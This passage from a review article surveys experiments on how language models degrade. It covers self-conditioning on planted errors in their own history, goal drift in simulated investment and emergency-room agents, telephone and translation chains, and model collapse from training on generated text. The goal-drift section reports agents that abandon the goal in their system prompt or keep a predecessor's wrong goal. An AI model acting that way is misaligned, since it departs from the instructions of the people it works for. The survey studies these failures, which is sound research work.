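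The theorem doesn't predict self-conditioning, because it holds for any context, helpful or harmful, and even for a network with random weights. Innocenti and Achour note that their version covers only the generation of one token, whereas self-conditioning develops over many. Predicting whether a history full of errors leads to more errors would require knowing what the attention layer has learned to do with such a history.

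Dherin and colleagues describe a way to turn the implicit change into a real one. They approximate the many token-dependent changes with a single fixed "thought patch" and add it to the weights so the model no longer needs the prompt. If an engineer did this with a session that contained the agent's mistakes, the patch could carry those mistakes into every later session that used it.

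## Experiments that alter what a fixed model reads

A language model keeps nothing from one turn of a conversation to the next except the text in its context. At each turn, the program running the model resends the transcript, with each part marked as the user's or the model's. A researcher can rewrite the model's earlier answers before resending the transcript, and the model will process the rewritten answers exactly as if it had given them.

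If two runs use the same weights and differ only in the history the model reads, any systematic difference in the next answer must come from that history. These experiments involve no training, so neither model collapse nor continual-learning drift can be the cause. For the same reason, the experiments don't show what training on the altered text would do.

### A running sum with planted errors

Sinha and colleagues designed a task in which every step is easy and only the length makes it hard. Their prompt contains a dictionary that gives each of 100 common five-letter words a whole number between −99 and 99. In each turn the model receives one or more words, looks up their values and adds them to a running total. If the first two words are "alarm" (88) and "coach" (−31), the total should be 57. If the next two are "doubt" (−64) and "cable" (−32), it should be −39. The prompt supplies both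 the facts and the plan, so a failure can't come from missing knowledge or poor planning.

The first runs contained no planted errors. They tested Qwen3 models with 4 to 32 billion weights and Gemma3 models with 4 to 27 billion, giving them one word per turn and allowing no written reasoning. All but the two smallest models were almost always right on the first turn, but even the best one, Qwen3-32B, had less than a 50% chance of completing 15 turns without a mistake. By the task-length formula, a constant accuracy of about 95.5% per turn would give the same result, but per-turn accuracy fell as the task went on. The models were nearly perfect when they only had to look up values or only had to add two numbers, but they struggled to do both while keeping a running total.

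They then planted errors in the history to separate the effect of length from self-conditioning. Larger models did better on the error-free history, and three models with more than 200 billion weights (Kimi-K2, DeepSeek-V3 and Qwen3-235B) were almost perfect at turn 100. Yet their accuracy also fell steadily as the share of planted errors rose. Length can't explain this fall, because the clean and faulty histories were equally long. Increasing model size therefore largely removed the effect of length over 100 turns, but not self-conditioning.

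The Qwen3 thinking models, which are trained to write out their reasoning before they answer, behaved differently. Their accuracy at turn 100 stayed about the same whatever the share of planted errors, even when every earlier answer was wrong. Sinha and colleagues suggest two reasons. Reinforcement learning rewards success at the task, so it may weaken the tendency to continue a text in the most likely way. The program also deletes the reasoning from earlier turns, so the model works on each turn more independently. The researchers read the reasoning and found that it didn't refer back to earlier answers.

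In this task a model can ignore its earlier answers without losing information, since all the words and their values are still in the context. But an agent that has edited files or sold shares has to start its next step from the results of those actions.

Written reasoning alone did not prevent self-conditioning in Gemma3 models, which were instructed to reason step by step and had artificial reasoning in their histories. This test is harder to interpret, though, because changing only the final answers leaves correct reasoning followed by wrong results, and writing faulty reasoning as well requires researchers to choose the faults.

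Thinking protects models more in some tasks than in others. In *Contextual Drag*, Cheng, Zhu and colleagues (2026) gave 11 reasoning models one or two wrong draft solutions to a problem and told them to check the drafts before writing a new solution. On 13 problems from AIME 2025, an American mathematics competition, one wrong draft lowered GPT-5's accuracy from 87.5% to 81.7% and Qwen3-32B's from 54.8% to 31.3%. On problems from another competition, GPT-5 did slightly better with a wrong draft than without one. Smaller models generally suffered more. On most tasks, accuracy remained well below its level without a draft even when the prompt explicitly labelled the draft as wrong.

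These drafts, most of them from other models, were attempts at the same problem the model had to solve, whereas the planted errors in the running sum were in earlier turns. But Cheng and colleagues also had GPT-OSS-20B, a small open model from OpenAI, repeatedly revise its own previous attempt. Its accuracy fell over the rounds, while the accuracy of a majority vote among independent attempts rose. The Qwen3 result therefore doesn't prove that thinking models are immune, and is best read as a finding about histories that a model can set aside.

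### Why errors might lead to more errors

Sinha and colleagues propose that errors lead to more errors because a wrong sum is a likely continuation of a series of wrong sums. They connect this with in-context learning, the ability to pick up a task from examples in the prompt. Their own prompt relies on this ability, using worked examples to teach the answer format. A model that imitates good examples may also imitate its own wrong answers. Larger models are better at this kind of imitation, which would explain why size doesn't help.

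Exposure bias is an older idea. During ordinary training, a model predicts each token from real preceding text. When it generates text, it continues from its own words, including mistakes that may be rare in its training data, and it has had little practice at recovering from them. In 2015, Ranzato and colleagues proposed reinforcement learning as a remedy because it trains the model on sequences that contain its own mistakes. Sinha and colleagues describe exposure bias as a similar problem at the level of single tokens, and their result for thinking models is consistent with that remedy.

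If the problem is unfamiliar text, a faulty history should make a model less reliable in general, whereas if the problem is imitation, the new errors should resemble the old ones. Accuracy scores from the running sum can't distinguish between these two explanations, but Cheng and colleagues found that the Game of 24 can be used to do so. In this game, a player combines four numbers with ordinary arithmetic to make 24. Every solution can be drawn as a tree, and the number of edits needed to turn one tree into another measures how similar two solutions are. After reading a wrong draft, the models wrote solutions closer to that draft than those they wrote without it, which supports the imitation explanation.

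Gumaan's experiments on small agents also fit this explanation. When a transcript showed the same call failing twice, the log probability of repeating it rose by 3.33 nats, and with three failures it rose by 4.03. An error message that quoted the failed call added 0.71 nats, about doubling the probability, although the message gave no new reason to try the call again.

Sinha and colleagues note that their task is artificial and has only one correct plan, while a real agent chooses among many actions and may have several good plans. They call success on the task necessary but not sufficient for reliable work on long tasks. They also present self-conditioning as a trait of current models (those they tested date from 2025) that fine-tuning might change, not as a property of all transformers.

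To check for the effect in more realistic settings, they read annotated failures from three agent benchmarks. They judged that about 20% of the failures in GAIA (questions for a general assistant), 33% in WebShop (online shopping) and 48% in ALFWorld (household tasks in a text world) resembled self-conditioning. Nobody edited these histories, so one misunderstanding could have caused both the early and the later mistakes.

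Planted errors may be an imperfect substitute for the errors a model makes itself. In *Synthetic Error Injection Fails to Elicit Self-Correction In Language Models* (2025), researchers trained models to correct errors inserted into their reasoning. The models learned to correct the inserted errors but not their own. This was a training experiment, so it doesn't contradict the running-sum result, but self-conditioning on a model's real mistakes could be stronger or weaker than the planted errors indicate.

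### A false count and a block of irrelevant text

Serval (2026), in *Context Injection and Long-Horizon Reliability*, scored each part of a task separately, since a single accuracy figure can hide which part failed. The model, Qwen3-8B with thinking turned off, processes a ledger of 400 records, one per message. For each record, it writes the number of records received so far, the record's code, the sum of two numbers and a token it has to copy. If the code has appeared before, the model must report a duplicate instead. Its replies stay in the history.

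When its replies were left unedited, the model never miscounted in 8,000 steps. Serval then changed one of the model's replies, at around step 100, to make the count 10 too high. In all 20 runs, the count was still 10 too high about 16 to 20 steps later. In 20 more runs with the same change, each later message came after a short reminder of the last valid count. The model returned to the true count within two steps in all 20 of these runs.

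This differs from the running sum. By Sinha and colleagues' scoring rule, every reply after the false count would be right, since each adds 1 to the previous value. The error persisted without causing new ones. The task also requires the model to carry the count forward from line to line, and continuing from the latest value is a reasonable way to do that.

The count could also fail without any false value. When Serval put a block of irrelevant prose and made-up codes before each message, the model miscounted in all 20 runs, and the same happened on a second computer. On one of the two computers, 5,072 of 8,000 lines had a wrong count. Errors in the code or the sum hardly changed, at 0.6% of steps with the block and 0.8% without it. A task-relevant list of the codes that had already appeared also caused miscounts in all 20 runs, though it reduced errors in spotting duplicates.

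The first wrong count in such a run is in-context drift caused by irrelevant text rather than by self-conditioning, because the history did not yet contain a wrong count for the model to copy. The error usually persisted after that because the model reused the wrong value from its own replies.

Reminders helped here too, but only when they were repeated. Over 200 steps with the irrelevant block, the count failed in 15 of 20 runs. It failed in none when a true reminder preceded each message, and in 19 when neutral text of the same length replaced the reminder. In another set of runs, Serval gave a single reminder just after the first error. Of the 15 runs with an error, 4 stayed correct to the end after the reminder, 5 never recovered, and the other 6 relapsed or ended too soon to tell. In all these tests the reminder came from a program that had access to the true count, which an agent in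 practical use may not have.

The model's ability to spot duplicates got worse without any interference. The error rate rose from about 0.2% per step in the first half of a run to 1.1% in the second, partly because repeats at long distances can only occur late. But the model also reported new codes as duplicates 39 times in the second half, compared with once in the first. When Serval counted only steps that followed an error-free history, the rate still rose, from 3 errors in 2,682 steps to 5 in 385. The counts are small, but they suggest that this decline can occur without self-conditioning.

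The study tested only compressed models from one family, on a single task in French. Keeping a count that rises by 1 is much easier than keeping a running sum of two-digit numbers, which is probably why the count stayed accurate for 400 steps and the sum did not.

### From wrong answers to abandoned goals

The history in a model's context can contain examples of the model pursuing the wrong goal as well as giving wrong answers. The usual test for this comes from Arike, Donoway and colleagues (2025), in *Technical Report*. An agent manages the portfolio of a fictional investment firm, and its system prompt (the standing instructions at the start of the context) sets one goal, such as minimising the carbon emissions of the companies it invests in. The available shares suit either low emissions or high profits, but not both. The agent then receives news articles and emails that favour the other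 goal but never order it to switch. In a second version, the system prompt includes instructions to pursue profit for a time as a means to the real goal, then return to cutting emissions.

Arike and colleagues score goal drift by comparing the agent with the same model in a run without pressure. If the model puts 80% of its budget into suitable shares without pressure and 60% with it, the score is 0.2. A second score measures failure to sell unsuitable shares after the temporary phase. All four models drifted, but by very different amounts. Claude 3.5 Sonnet never bought the wrong shares in 240 runs with a temporary phase, while GPT-4o mini drifted substantially after a phase of only 16 steps.

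They then altered the history to find the cause. In one test, they replaced the temporary phase with a single repeated token, which kept the distance from the system prompt but removed the record of the agent's trades. Drift was much lower for nearly every model. In another test, they kept the user's messages but replaced the agent's replies with meaningless strings. Agents failed to do their job more often when the context contained more of these replies. The researchers conclude that imitation of earlier behaviour matters more than distance from the system prompt. They call the second test only suggestive because most of its correlations were not statistically significant. That test also shows agents imitating meaningless text, which differs from imitating the pursuit of a goal.

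Menon, Saebo and colleagues (2026), in *Inherited Goal Drift*, repeated the simulation with newer models. Their score depends on the portfolio at each step:

drift = 0.5 − 0.5 · (suitable − unsuitable) / total budget

An agent scores 0 if all its investments are in suitable shares, 1 if all are in unsuitable shares, and 0.3 if 70% are in suitable shares and 30% in unsuitable ones. When the goal was profit and the agents faced 30 steps of pressure to cut emissions, GPT-4o-mini drifted and the seven newer models' scores stayed close to 0.

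In the next test, a newer model took over from GPT-4o-mini, which had drifted over 30 steps. The newer model received the whole history and continued for 10 steps under the original goal. Several models that had resisted the pressure now drifted. Qwen3-235B and the standard version of Gemini 2.5 Flash mostly made trades that increased the drift. The thinking versions of Gemini 2.5 Flash and Claude Sonnet 4.5 usually identified the right goal but didn't fully return to it. Only GPT-5-mini and GPT-5.1 recovered consistently.

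A successor inherits the portfolio along with the transcript, so its score is high before it acts. In a related test with a temporary phase, most models put new money into the right shares but failed to sell the old ones. They may have cleaned up incompletely rather than adopted a wrong goal. The result also depended on the prompt's wording, as GPT-5-mini recovered fully only when the prompt stated that the budget included shares the fund already held. The purchases by Qwen3-235B and Gemini 2.5 Flash are better evidence of a wrong goal, because inherited shares can't explain new trades in the wrong direction.

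### Inherited histories and a model's own history

Strictly, self-conditioning involves a model's own earlier behaviour, so neither the takeover test, where GPT-4o-mini made the earlier trades, nor the running sum, where a program wrote the errors, shows it. But a fixed model's output depends on the text and on the markers that assign each part to the user or the model. If the transcript presents the trades as the model's own, their real author can make a difference only through traces in the text, such as a different style or mistakes that the successor would not make.

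A takeover test does not show on its own how often drift would arise in practice. In the toy model P(error) = a + b·f, the test sets f, the share of past errors, by hand. It therefore reveals b, the strength of the feedback, but not a, the error rate after a clean history. The newer models seem to have an a close to zero in this simulation, since they hardly drifted on their own, but several have a substantial b. Such a model is safe when it works alone but at risk if it continues a weaker model's work. Arike and colleagues had earlier found a hint of this, as Claude 3.5 Sonnet made unsuitable trades only after continuing GPT-4o mini's history, though most of their individual comparisons were not statistically significant.

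Menon and colleagues also tested models on their own histories. A model pursued profit for 15 steps, and then the researchers changed the goal in the system prompt to lowering emissions. The same model continued for 10 more steps. They counted a run as a successful switch if the average drift away from profit was above 0.8.

| Model | After taking over from GPT-4o-mini | After its own history under the opposite goal |
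|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1, GPT-5-mini | Returned to the set goal | Switched |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, thinking | Recovered in part | Switched |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, standard | Continued the drift | Switched |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5, thinking | Recovered in part | Mostly switched |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5, standard | Drifted to some extent | Consistently failed to switch |
| Qwen3-235B | Continued the drift | Consistently failed to switch |

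The failures of Qwen3-235B and the standard Claude Sonnet 4.5 fit the strict definition, since each model repeated behaviour it had produced itself. That behaviour was correct when it first occurred, so self-conditioning doesn't require an initial mistake. Menon and colleagues had suspected that a model might be especially prone to continue its own output, but their results can't confirm this because no test compared the effect of a model's own history with that of another model's. Gemini 2.5 Flash showed the opposite pattern, as it gave up its own earlier goal but continued GPT-4o-mini's drift.

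How reliably a model follows its system prompt also doesn't fully explain why some families drift more than others. Qwen3-235B was among the models most prone to drift, even though it followed the system prompt more often than any model outside the GPT family in a separate test where the user's goal contradicted the one in the system prompt.

The results differed in a second setting, a simulated emergency room, where the agent had to place insured patients ahead of uninsured ones while messages and patients' deaths pressured it to treat the sickest first. After a takeover under pressure, only Qwen3-235B failed to return to the assigned order. Menon and colleagues think the most likely reason for the difference is that the task is simpler, since the agent only sorts a queue. They also mention shorter simulations and the models' own preferences between the two values. The first setting had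 only 10 runs per condition and the second only 5, so the ranking of the models is less certain than the general finding that a model can resist pressure and still be influenced by a bad history.

### Drift that levels off

If behaviour in the context encourages more of the same, one might expect a long conversation to get worse without limit. *Drift No More?* presents evidence against this. The researchers compared each test model with GPT-4.1, which served as the standard of good behaviour. Both models read the same conversation, and the divergence Dₜ is the KL divergence between their predictions at turn t, a measure of how far apart the two sets of probabilities are. They describe its course with a recurrence:

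Dₜ₊₁ = Dₜ + g(Dₜ) + ηₜ − δₜ

Here g is the systematic change, η is a random disturbance no larger than ε, and δ is the effect of a reminder. Suppose g pulls the divergence towards a level D\*, so that each turn multiplies the remaining distance by some λ between 0 and 1. Then, without reminders,

|Dₜ − D\*| ≤ λᵗ · |D₀ − D\*| + ε / (1 − λ)

With λ = 0.5 and ε = 1, the divergence ends up within 2 units of D\*. This limit follows from the assumption that such a pull exists, and experiments are needed to test whether real conversations have one.

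One of the experiments was a rewriting task of eight turns. The model had to summarise a passage in exactly three bullet points, in a formal tone and within a word limit, while the user asked for a more and more conversational style. The other used simulated customer-service conversations in which the tested models played the customer. In neither did the divergence keep growing. For the rewriting task, the researchers fitted a straight line to the change from one turn to the next:

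Dₜ₊₁ − Dₜ = c + m · Dₜ

The change is zero at D = −c/m. This level was 14.8 for Llama-3.1-70B (c = 15.5, m = −1.05) and 20.4 for Llama-3.1-8B. The researchers interpret the negative slopes as a restoring force.

A slope near −1 has a simpler explanation. If the divergence varied randomly and independently around a fixed average, the slope would be −1, because an unusually high value tends to be followed by a lower one. Such a series doesn't grow, so the data support the claim that divergence stayed bounded over eight turns, but they don't show that anything pulled it back. Eight turns also provide only seven changes to fit. With reminders, the slope for Llama-3.1-8B was −2.44, which in this equation would produce wider and wider swings instead of a stable level, so that value is probably due to noise.

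In the rewriting task, reminders lowered the estimated level from 20.4 to 17.6 for Llama-3.1-8B, but it rose from 14.8 to 15.7 for Llama-3.1-70B. In the customer-service conversations, reminders at turns 4 and 7 reduced average divergence by 6% to 12% for all three models tested.

None of this contradicts the running-sum experiment, in which Sinha and colleagues compared a model's answers with known correct ones over 100 turns. *Drift No More?* compares two models that read the same history. If a faulty history pushes both in the same direction, the divergence between them may not change. An error rate can also be bounded but high, as in the toy model with strong feedback. Still, the finding is evidence against the assumption that every long conversation must keep getting worse.

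### Chains in which each output becomes the next prompt

In the experiments described so far, the history grows and the model can still read the original instructions. Other researchers have studied chains in which a model rewrites a text and passes only the result to a new session of the model, which rewrites it again, as in the children's game of telephone.

Perez, Kovač and colleagues (2024), in *When LLMs Play the Telephone Game*, ran such chains for 50 steps with six models and 20 starting texts. The instruction was to rephrase the text, to take inspiration from it or to continue it. At each step they measured the text's toxicity, positivity, difficulty and length. To find out whether different starting texts ended up alike, they fitted a line that predicts a property at the end of the chain from its initial value:

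final value = I + s · initial value

If s is between −1 and 1, repeated chains approach the value I / (1 − s), which they call an attractor of strength 1 − s. With I = 800 characters and s = 0.2, for example, texts of any length would approach 1,000 characters. Every combination of model, task and property had such an attractor, but this is a weak finding by itself because most noisy copying gives a slope below 1. The differences in strength are more informative. Attraction was strongest when the model had the most freedom. It was also stronger for toxicity, which quickly fell to almost zero, than for the other properties.

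This looks like model collapse, because varied texts become more alike as unusual features disappear. Mohamed, Geng and colleagues (2025) make this connection in *LLM as a Broken Telephone*, where they had small models translate English texts into another language and back, up to 100 times. One news item was originally about a lorry driver who was fined because his load of slabs fell off and wrecked a passing car worth £50,000. After 100 rounds through Thai, it was about a small car that had received $50,000 in compensation after a collision with a large rock and an explosion. On news articles, Llama-3.1-8B lost facts more than four times as fast through Thai as through French. When two models shared the work and each round passed through four languages, about 5% of the facts remained after ten rounds.

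These translation chains involve no retraining. The model that produces the hundredth version has the same weights as the one that produced the first, and it would translate the original article as well as ever. The loss is in the document. The chain can't recover a fact once a version has left it out, but anyone who has kept the original can start again. This also isn't self-conditioning in the strict sense, since each session's input is a text to translate, with no record of the model's earlier mistakes.

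If so, the loss at each step doesn't need to increase, and more recent results allow a rough check. Laban, Schnabel and Neville (2026), in *LLMs Corrupt Your Documents When You Delegate*, tested 19 models on documents from 52 professional fields. One session makes a change, such as splitting an accounting ledger into separate files by category, and another session reverses it, so a perfect model would restore the original exactly. After ten such round trips, three of the leading models of spring 2026 had lost or corrupted about 25% of the content on average. Python code was an exception, and 17 of the 19 models preserved it.

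In Laban and colleagues' chains, the best model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, scored 96.8% after one round trip. If every later round trip had preserved the same share, the score after ten would have been 72%, but it was 81%. For Claude Opus 4.6, the same calculation predicts 55%, but the measured score was 73%. The damage therefore accumulated at a slowing rate, possibly because the most fragile parts of a document break first. The averages show no sign that earlier corruption made later corruption more likely.

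A low temperature limits the loss of facts in these chains but speeds up model collapse in a training loop. When Mohamed and colleagues set the temperature close to zero for translation through French, the texts lost a few facts in the first two rounds and then stayed stable. At a temperature of 1, they lost facts fastest and kept losing them throughout. A developer who lowers the temperature to protect a document in a chain, and later trains a model on the results, would therefore speed up model collapse.

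## Experiments that train models on generated data

To study model collapse, researchers usually build a chain of models in which each one learns from the output of the one before:

1. Train model 0 on real data.
2. Use model 0 to generate a new dataset, usually of the same size.
3. Train model 1 on the generated data, sometimes with a share of real data mixed in.
4. Use model 1 to generate the data for model 2, and repeat.
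5. Test every model on the same real data, which none of them saw in training.

The usual test score for language models is perplexity, the exponential of the average loss per token. Lower perplexity is better. A model that gave every correct token a probability of 1/34 would have a perplexity of 34.

This design doesn't measure drift within a conversation. Each test starts with a new context, without the model's earlier answers, so any systematic difference between model 0 and model 9 must come from their weights. A model could show no damage after ten generations of training and still copy its own mistakes over a hundred turns of conversation. Self-conditioning may affect the training text, because a model generates each passage partly from its own earlier words, but the design can't separate this effect from other flaws in the data.

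Step 3 does not specify which weights the new model starts from. If every generation starts from the same base model, damage can pass from one generation to the next only through the data. Starting each generation from its predecessor's weights also makes the process continual learning, so forgetting could add to the damage.

### OPT-125M and Wikipedia

Shumailov and colleagues ran the best-known experiment of this kind on OPT-125M, a Meta model with 125 million weights. They fine-tuned it on wikitext2, about 2 million tokens of Wikipedia text, which lowered its perplexity from 115 to 34. To make the next dataset, they split the training text into 64-token blocks, gave the model each block and recorded its prediction of the next 64 tokens. A model without errors would have reproduced the original articles.

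In one version, no real text remained in the training data after the first generation, and the models trained for five epochs (passes through the data). They still learned part of the task, but less well than model 0. In another version, the models trained for ten epochs on data that kept a random 10% of the original, and performance declined only slightly. Because the two versions differed in both the number of epochs and the share of real data, comparing them doesn't isolate the effect of keeping the 10%.

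The article gives the decline without real data as "from 20 to 28 perplexity points", which is hard to reconcile with a starting value of 34. *Model Collapse Does Not Mean What You Think* (Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues, 2025) describes the curve from the 2023 preprint more fully. Perplexity rose at first, then fell and levelled off at 12.5% to 50% above the first model's. Starting from 34, it would end between 38 and 51, still far better than the 115 before fine-tuning.

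The samples look worse than one would expect from these averages. Given a passage about medieval church towers, model 0 continued with Revival architecture in London. Model 1 placed a St Peter's Basilica in Buenos Aires, and model 5 wrote about something that had been translated into more than 100 languages. Over the generations, the models produced more text to which model 0 would have assigned high probability, but also a growing minority of passages that model 0 would never have written.

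Shumailov and colleagues generated the text with a beam search, which keeps the five most likely partial continuations at each step. Like a low temperature, this favours common text in every generation, so the experiment doesn't measure how much damage random sampling would do by itself. They also based later generations on the model that did best on real validation text, which probably made the decline smaller. Herel's *Collapse of Self-trained Language Models* reports a more severe outcome for GPT-2, an early OpenAI model, whose output became repetitive after extended training on its own text.

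### Eight definitions and one disputed figure

Whether the OPT-125M result counts as collapse depends on the definition. Schaeffer and colleagues read 28 papers on the subject and found eight definitions in use, many of them never stated explicitly. They group them into three families:

| Family | Model collapse has occurred if |
|---|---|
| Loss on real data | the loss rises catastrophically, usually with no stated threshold |
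| | the loss is at all higher than after training on real data alone |
| | the loss grows without limit over the generations |
| Shape of the distribution | the variance, or diversity, shrinks towards zero |
| | whole groups of typical cases disappear or blend together |
| | rare cases disappear |
| | the models produce examples that the real distribution doesn't contain |
| Value of additional data | performance no longer improves with more data in the way it does for real data |

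They also list the changed value of data in the second family, though it fits the third better.

OPT-125M collapsed by the strict criterion of any increase in loss, and also by the criterion of impossible examples, which Schaeffer and colleagues think the original article relied on. They judge that it didn't collapse by the criteria of unlimited loss, blended groups or missing rare cases. Their judgment on rare cases is the least certain because, as they point out, an average perplexity can hide heavy losses on unusual text.

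Two teams drew opposite conclusions from the same figure because they define collapse differently. Alemohammad and colleagues trained StyleGAN2, an image generator, on photographs of faces and a growing collection of its own images. FID, a standard measure of the distance between generated and real images, doubled by the fifth generation and then levelled off. Alemohammad and colleagues called this collapse because the score was worse than with real data alone. Gerstgrasser and colleagues cited the figure as evidence that accumulating data avoids collapse, because the score had stopped getting worse. Both descriptions are correct, but under either definition a developer would still have to decide whether a doubled FID is acceptable.

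### Is collapse readily avoidable?

Gerstgrasser and colleagues also compared replacing and accumulating data in experiments. The loss on real data kept growing when they replaced data and stayed bounded when they accumulated it, which agreed with the theorems about Gaussians and regression. Kazdan and colleagues tried a compromise, accumulating all the data but training each model on only a sample of it. The loss seemed to stabilise there too, but nobody had proved that it must by the time Schaeffer and colleagues reviewed the work.

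These experiments support a claim about average loss. Schaeffer and colleagues knew of no work linking the choice between replacing and accumulating data to the other kinds of definition of model collapse, so the results don't establish that accumulating data preserves rare cases.

Schaeffer and colleagues argue that the most alarming forms of collapse are readily avoidable. (Schaeffer also co-authored the Gerstgrasser paper.) They note that existing internet text remains available after a model is trained, and that developers already hold large stores of text from before chatbots. Training sets are growing, from 1.4 trillion tokens for Meta's first Llama model to 15 trillion for the third, and filtering is improving. Under these conditions, they expect loss to rise neither catastrophically nor without limit, even if the share of real data keeps falling. They do expect models to lose some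 rare cases, but don't know how many or how fast, and they think the returns to additional data may change.

They also estimate how long total collapse would take, using a simple model in which each generation draws D items at random from the previous generation's D items. They calculate that the time until only one kind of item remains is proportional to D times the entropy of the original distribution, a measure of its variety. With about a quadrillion tokens of public text, developers could train trillions of models before noticing any effect.

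The formula overstates the time to total collapse when there are very many kinds of item, because after about 2D generations on average, all D items descend from a single original, however varied the original set was. This correction makes no practical difference for a quadrillion tokens, but total collapse is the slowest kind of damage. In the same simple model, an item that occurs once has a 37% chance of being absent from the next generation.

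Dohmatob and colleagues proved a result they call strong model collapse. According to Ott's summary, a model can stop improving as its training set grows even if only 0.1% of the data is generated. Xie and Hu also write that even a small proportion of generated data can cause collapse.

The two positions are more compatible than they sound, as a small calculation can illustrate. Suppose someone estimates the mean of a quantity with variance 1 from n values, and a fixed share p of these values comes from a model whose mean is off by b. The expected squared error is

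1/n + (p·b)²

More data reduces only the first term. With p = 0.001 and b = 1, the second term is one millionth. That is negligible with a thousand values, but with a billion, the error is about 1,000 times what it would be with real data alone. At that point more data no longer helps, as Dohmatob and colleagues warn. The error is still tiny, though, and it grows without limit only if b does.

The two sides therefore use different standards of comparison. Dohmatob and colleagues ask what the same amount of real data would have achieved, while Gerstgrasser and colleagues ask whether the loss keeps rising from one generation to the next. They also make different assumptions about whether the share of generated data stays fixed as the dataset grows, and about b, the systematic error in the generated data. If better models and filters reduce b, the minimum achievable error falls too, and adding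 some generated text may even help if it corrects faults in the real text. Experiments are needed to measure how large these effects are in practice.

### Generated text in pretraining

Kang, Ardalani and colleagues (2025) ran the largest experiment on this question, reported in *Demystifying Synthetic Data in LLM Pre-training*. They trained over 1,000 language models from scratch, with up to 3 billion weights, on up to 200 billion tokens. The real data came from Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages, without quality filtering. Mistral-Instruct-7B, a model with 7 billion weights, generated two main kinds of text. It rephrased real web pages, either in the style of an encyclopedia or as questions and answers, and it wrote new textbook chapters from outlines based on web pages.

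For a model of fixed size, they described the loss with a scaling law:

L(D) = B / D^β + E

where D is the number of training tokens, B and β determine how quickly the loss falls, and E is the loss that would remain with unlimited data. They fitted the curves to runs of up to 100 billion tokens and then predicted the loss at 200 billion, with an average error of 0.41%. They tested the models on 14 kinds of English text and on Wikipedia articles.

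| Training data | Compared with web text alone |
|---|---|
| All rephrased | No faster, and probably worse for larger models |
| One third rephrased | Reaches the same loss 5 to 10 times faster when there is a lot of data |
| Two thirds rephrased | Similar to one third, but slightly less good for larger models |
| All textbooks | Clearly worse |
| Two thirds textbooks | Worse |
| One third textbooks | Better after about 20 billion tokens, with a smaller advantage for larger models |

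The best share of rephrased text settled at around 30%. Generators with more than about 8 billion weights didn't necessarily produce better training data.

These results contradict the claim that a small share of generated text always does harm. They fit the idea that the type of text matters, since a rephrased page takes its content from a real document, while a textbook chapter depends much more on what the generator learned in training. Some of the benefit may also come from cleaning up bad prose. The comparison was with unfiltered web pages, so a developer who already filters carefully might gain less. The experiment covered only one round of training on generated data. Kang and colleagues call their results mixed evidence on collapse, because rephrased text caused no degradation at the scales they considered, while the textbook mixtures showed patterns that the theory predicts.

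Du, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Characterizing Model Behavior Under Synthetic Data Training*, fine-tuned Pythia models with 410 million to 12 billion parameters, replacing up to half of the task data with unfiltered output from the same model. They report that performance held steady until generated data made up about 20% of the total, and fell more steeply beyond 30%. When half the data was generated, the 6.9-billion-parameter model's accuracy on school mathematics problems dropped from 24.1% to 14.2%.

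However, the paper's thresholds are unreliable. At a share of 30%, this model's accuracy on the same task after the same round is 19.3% in one table and 23.8% in another. Depending on the table, the model lost either a fifth of its accuracy or almost none. Unfiltered wrong solutions plausibly do more harm as their share rises, but the paper does not show that 20% is safe.

It is also unclear whether larger models cope better. Du and colleagues found that when 30% of the training data was generated, the smallest model lost 38% of its mathematical accuracy and the largest only 16%, but these figures come from the same doubtful set of results. Kang and colleagues found that larger models tolerated a high share of generated text less well. According to Ott, the theory of Dohmatob and colleagues also predicts that larger models can suffer more damage, as long as they are too small to fit their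 training data exactly.

### Which features of language change

Average loss doesn't measure how the text itself changes. Liu (2026), in *Self-Training Doesn't Flatten Language — It Restructures It*, tracked 17 features of English across eleven generations of text from five models with 124 million to 2.8 billion weights. In each generation, the model wrote 3,000 texts of 256 tokens and then trained for one epoch on those texts alone, starting from its current weights.

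In GPT-2, the smallest of the five models, connecting words such as "however" and "moreover" became 126% more frequent, hedges such as "perhaps" 44% and em-dashes 29%. Question marks fell by 92%, parentheses by 57%, passive verbs by 56% and subjunctives by 53%. Common measures of complexity rose. Words got longer, vocabulary within a passage became more varied, and the grammatical trees of sentences grew 45% deeper, mostly because the model strung clauses together. GPT-2's perplexity on its own output fell from 41 to 13. A developer who monitored only these overall measures might have thought the model was improving.

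Liu proposes that a feature's fate depends on its structural depth, the number of nested grammatical relations it requires. Connecting words have depth 0 because a writer can insert them almost anywhere, while passives have depth 2 and subjunctives depth 3. Across all five models, depth predicted the rate of change better than frequency did, with rank correlations of 0.54 and 0.23. If this is right, the usual account, in which the rarest items vanish first, is incomplete. The average changes for four of the models show how far the pattern holds:

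| Model | Depth 0 | Depth 1 | Depth 2 | Depth 3 (subjunctive only) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | +25% | −10% | −47% | −53% |
| Pythia-410M | +252% | +79% | +25% | −71% |
| Pythia-1.4B | +200% | +50% | +131% | −44% |
| Pythia-2.8B | +345% | +51% | −3% | +4% |

Surface markers grew in all four models, but the features at depth 2 declined sharply as a group only in GPT-2. The 131% for Pythia-1.4B is due to a large increase in parentheses, and without them it would be 12%. In the largest model, complex syntax hardly changed on average. The paper's claim that deep syntax "dies" therefore applies mainly to GPT-2, and even there the correlation with depth wasn't statistically significant. Three shorter GPT-2 runs with different random seeds gave correlations of only 0.09 to 0.18.

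The growth of surface markers also depended on how the models generated text. With plain sampling at temperature 1, features at depths 0 and 1 fell by about 11% over five generations and those at depth 2 by 26.5%. With narrower sampling than in the main runs, nearly every feature declined. The main runs also used a repetition penalty, which makes a model less likely to reuse tokens and could by itself increase vocabulary variety. All 32 prompts were openings of declarative sentences, so the near-disappearance of question marks is probably an extreme case.

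As a control, Liu trained GPT-2 on the same schedule with fresh human text in every generation, and the correlation with depth was close to zero, at 0.04. Repeated updating alone therefore doesn't seem to produce the pattern. Some individual features still changed, and the fastest-growing one rose at a rate that would add up to about 58% over ten generations.

### Restarting or keeping the weights

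In *SIGMA*, Gu, Pang and colleagues (2026) compared two chains of models, one in which every generation started from the original weights and one in which each started from its predecessor's weights. They trained OPT-125M for 50 generations on continuations that the previous model had written for 1,000 short passages of technical documentation. Apart from the passages used as prompts, the data were entirely generated.

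To measure variety, they had each model answer a fixed set of prompts and used a separate program to turn each answer into a list of 384 numbers. Answers with similar meanings get similar lists, so if the answers resemble one another, the lists spread out in few directions. The main score is the logarithm of the determinant of a matrix built from these lists. It equals the sum of the logarithms of the spread in 384 independent directions.

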